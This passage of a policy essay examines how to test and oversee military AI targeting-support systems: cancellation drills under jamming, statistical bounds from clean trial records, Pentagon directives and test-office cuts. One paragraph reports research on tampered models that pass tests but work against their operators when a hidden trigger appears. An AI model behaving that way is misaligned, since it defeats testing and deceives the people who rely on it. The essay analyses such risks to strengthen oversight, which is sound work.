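Testers also need to simulate bad links realistically. Suppose people need 50 seconds to notice a problem and decide to cancel, each transmission takes 10 seconds, and the weapon accepts a cancel order for 75 seconds. That leaves time for two attempts. If each attempt fails 30% of the time, independently, the order gets through in 91% of attacks. But jamming usually lasts longer than a few seconds, so it can block both attempts. If both fail together 30% of the time, the order gets through in only 70% of attacks. Testers who drop messages at random will therefore overestimate how well cancellation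 works under jamming.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a safeguard passes every test. Its failure rate could still be well above zero, because rare failures may not show up in a short series of trials. If the chance of failure in each trial is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

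(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

If a safeguard passes n independent trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate p is about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. After 300 clean trials, testers can claim only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. To claim that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000.

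The last column of the table applies the bound to 13,000 attacks, the number of targets that an official said Maven had helped to strike in Iran.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures at that rate in 13,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 1,235 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 129 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

These are upper limits, and the real failure rate could be much lower. But a headquarters that has run 30 successful drills cannot rule out a failure in almost one attack in ten.

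A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would need roughly 4,700 trials to support a claimed failure rate of 0.1%. They also can't discard a bad series and report only the next clean one. If engineers fix the fault, the count starts again because the system has changed.

Full drills need people, so they can't be repeated thousands of times overnight as software tests can. At ten a day, 3,000 drills would take 300 days. Full drills will therefore mostly reveal common failures. To cover rare failures, a headquarters also has to run large automated tests of the software and, where possible, prove mathematically that the checker works correctly.

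### Why combat breaks the calculation

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent and that real operations resemble them. Even in a careful exercise, the trials may not be independent. Suppose ten crews each complete 30 drills without failing. If failures depend mainly on how a crew was trained, the 300 drills amount to little more than ten independent trials, and the bound is closer to 26% than to 1%.

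In war, failures also tend to occur together. One outdated database can produce dozens of false nominations, and reviewers are probably most tired and jamming heaviest on the night with the most attacks. Changed conditions can also make the model's own errors more frequent.

An enemy also looks for weaknesses that the testers missed. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how engineers spent six days training a detection system on Marines walking around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to approach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The earlier trials were a poor guide to how the system would perform once people tried to fool it.

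Some faults may stay hidden until an enemy exploits them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of tampered models that behave normally in tests but work against their operators when a particular trigger appears. Trials without the trigger would not reveal the fault, however many were run. According to research that Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite, such behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including attempts by testers to provoke it.

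The 3/n bound is still useful for checking exaggerated claims. If a supplier claims a failure rate below 0.1% after 200 trials, the trials do not support that claim even under ideal conditions. Under those conditions, 3,000 trials without a failure would support a rate of about 0.1%, but they would not establish that rate for a war.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Section 3 of the Department of Defense directive applies to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the Pentagon buys them. It requires their developers to:

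- test them in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and repeatedly against cyberattack;
- analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, which arises when parts of a system interact in ways nobody planned;
- confirm that the AI is robust and that they can reprogram it quickly with new data;
- collect data after the initial operational tests, and test later changes to make sure that critical safety features still work;
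- monitor whether changes in the design or the environment call for more tests.

A change in how a weapon moves between operating states, such as from searching to attacking, may require a new operational test of the whole system.

These are sensible requirements, but Section 3 sets no pass mark. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to officials, so a reader can't tell whether 300 clean trials would be enough or 3,000. However, the waiver for urgent military need covers the senior review but not Section 3, so officials who skip the review still have to test the weapon.

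Stand-alone decision-support systems appear to fall outside all of this. But the analysis of emergent behaviour would suit them well, because the Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it was building a network of AI agents to support targeting, according to NDTV.

A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 may partly close the gap. Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) reports that it requires each part of the department to verify performance benchmarks before deploying an AI-enabled capability and to monitor them continuously in use. However, each part also determines the risks and requirements for its own uses, so one in a hurry could choose an easy benchmark. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act provides for a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before that framework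 is ready.

### Retesting after an update

Suppose engineers run the old and new versions of a model on the same 1,000 stored files. The old version gets 50 wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, including 30 that the old version got right. Reviewers who have had months to learn the old version's weaknesses have not had time to learn about these new errors.

In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed experimentally that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make its users' decisions less accurate, because their expectations of when the AI will be wrong no longer hold. After each update, testers should therefore list the new errors, show them to the reviewers, and repeat the seeded-error test. They should also keep some test files secret from the developers, who could otherwise tune the model to pass.

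The headquarters can also run the new version in the background for a week while reviewers still see only the old version's nominations. Engineers then compare the two on current data, which delays the update but not the operation.

After a change, engineers need to retest only the safeguards it affects. A new radio calls for new cancellation drills but probably not new explanation tests, while a new model version affects almost everything except the checker's own code. If engineers cannot tell which safeguards a change affects, they should retest them all.

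### Monitoring and withdrawal

Once a system is in use, a headquarters can track how often reviewers reject its nominations, but a fall in the rejection rate from 70% to 40% could mean either that the model has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. Regular seeded-error tests help to distinguish the two, because attentive reviewers will still catch the planted errors. Analysts should also follow up a random sample of approved and rejected nominations.

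Commanders should decide before deployment which findings will lead them to restrict or withdraw the system, because in the middle of a campaign they can almost always find a reason to wait. The numbers in these examples are invented.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The checker lets a prohibited proposal through | Suspend all nominations until engineers have fixed and retested it |
| Reviewers reject fewer than 70% of planted nominations in a month | Halve the daily cap and look for the cause |
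| More than one in 20 cancellation drills fails | Suspend attacks on buildings until crews pass a new series |
| An attack hits a protected place | Suspend similar nominations until investigators have found the cause |

The person who applies these rules should not be accountable for the number of targets. The headquarters must also be able to work without the software, so staff should practise doing so. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeatedly deferring to AI can erode people's ability to make complex assessments themselves. If nobody can still build a target file by hand, a commander will be very reluctant to switch the system off.

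### The Pentagon's test office

A unit that tests its own system has reasons to be lenient, so Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983. The office independently judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Some of the duties in Section 3 of the directive apply only to the extent that the office's director orders.

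In May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, though reported figures differ depending on who is counted. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the order reduced the staff, including military personnel, from 94 to 46, or by about half. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) counts only civilian posts. The office had 126, of which 106 were filled, and kept 30, a 76% cut in authorised posts. Some posts later returned, bringing the total to 45 by January 2026.

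GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the cuts reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programs, including some outside their expertise. A halted support contract also disrupted the staff's access to test data for about two months. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because of the cuts and partly because some programs had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled others.

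Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office lost its emerging technologies directorate, although it gained a cyber unit. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs in a fast-track purchasing route. The auditors found an increased risk of undetected faults, but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts.

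Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. In a letter of 12 August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and provide the analysis behind them.

### What delay costs and what haste costs

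Hegseth defends faster purchasing by arguing that "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Troops who wait for a new system have to fight with the old one, and the enemy keeps fighting while the new one is tested. In February 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently requested vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, but the Pentagon did not buy them in large numbers until 2007. Many troops died in lighter vehicles in the meantime. Testing was not the main cause of that delay, but the case shows how delay can harm troops. Testing can also delay improvements to the safeguards themselves, such as a better no-strike check.

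The US Army sent the M16 rifle to Vietnam without adequately testing a change in its gunpowder, and the rifles jammed in combat. Warren and Norcross cite those malfunctions among the scandals that led Congress to create the test office. An unreliable rifle mainly endangers the soldier carrying it, but an unreliable decision-support system also endangers civilians, who have no say in how much risk the Pentagon accepts.

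The case for deploying a system quickly is strongest when troops have no workable alternative. It is much weaker for an update, because troops can keep using the old version during testing and go without only the improvements. If a faulty update raised the share of wrongful attacks by one percentage point, there would be about 130 more wrongful attacks in every 13,000. A week of testing seems a small delay by comparison, unless the update fixes an equally dangerous problem.

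Better organisation can also reduce the conflict. In December 2025, the GAO made 13 recommendations, which included involving testers early and testing in short, repeated rounds instead of at the end. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five and rejected one. According to the letter from Warren and Norcross, the department had carried out none of them by August 2026.

### What the public can see

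Published figures for fielded systems, such as the accuracy rates reported for Maven and Lavender, mostly describe the model. No armed force appears to have published how many planted false nominations its reviewers catch, how often its checker fails or how long a cancellation takes. The best public evidence on cancellation comes from the Kunduz investigation, which measured a real failure.

By 31 July 2026, the Pentagon's test office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website, including some that had been available for years. An official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The watchdog group POGO has put copies in a public archive.

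The official's concern is reasonable for details such as which frequencies disrupt a link or which disguises fool a camera, but less convincing for the results of human review. An enemy gains little from learning that reviewers rejected 48 of 60 planted errors, while legislators could use that figure to judge whether reviewers are checking the machine's recommendations or simply approving them.
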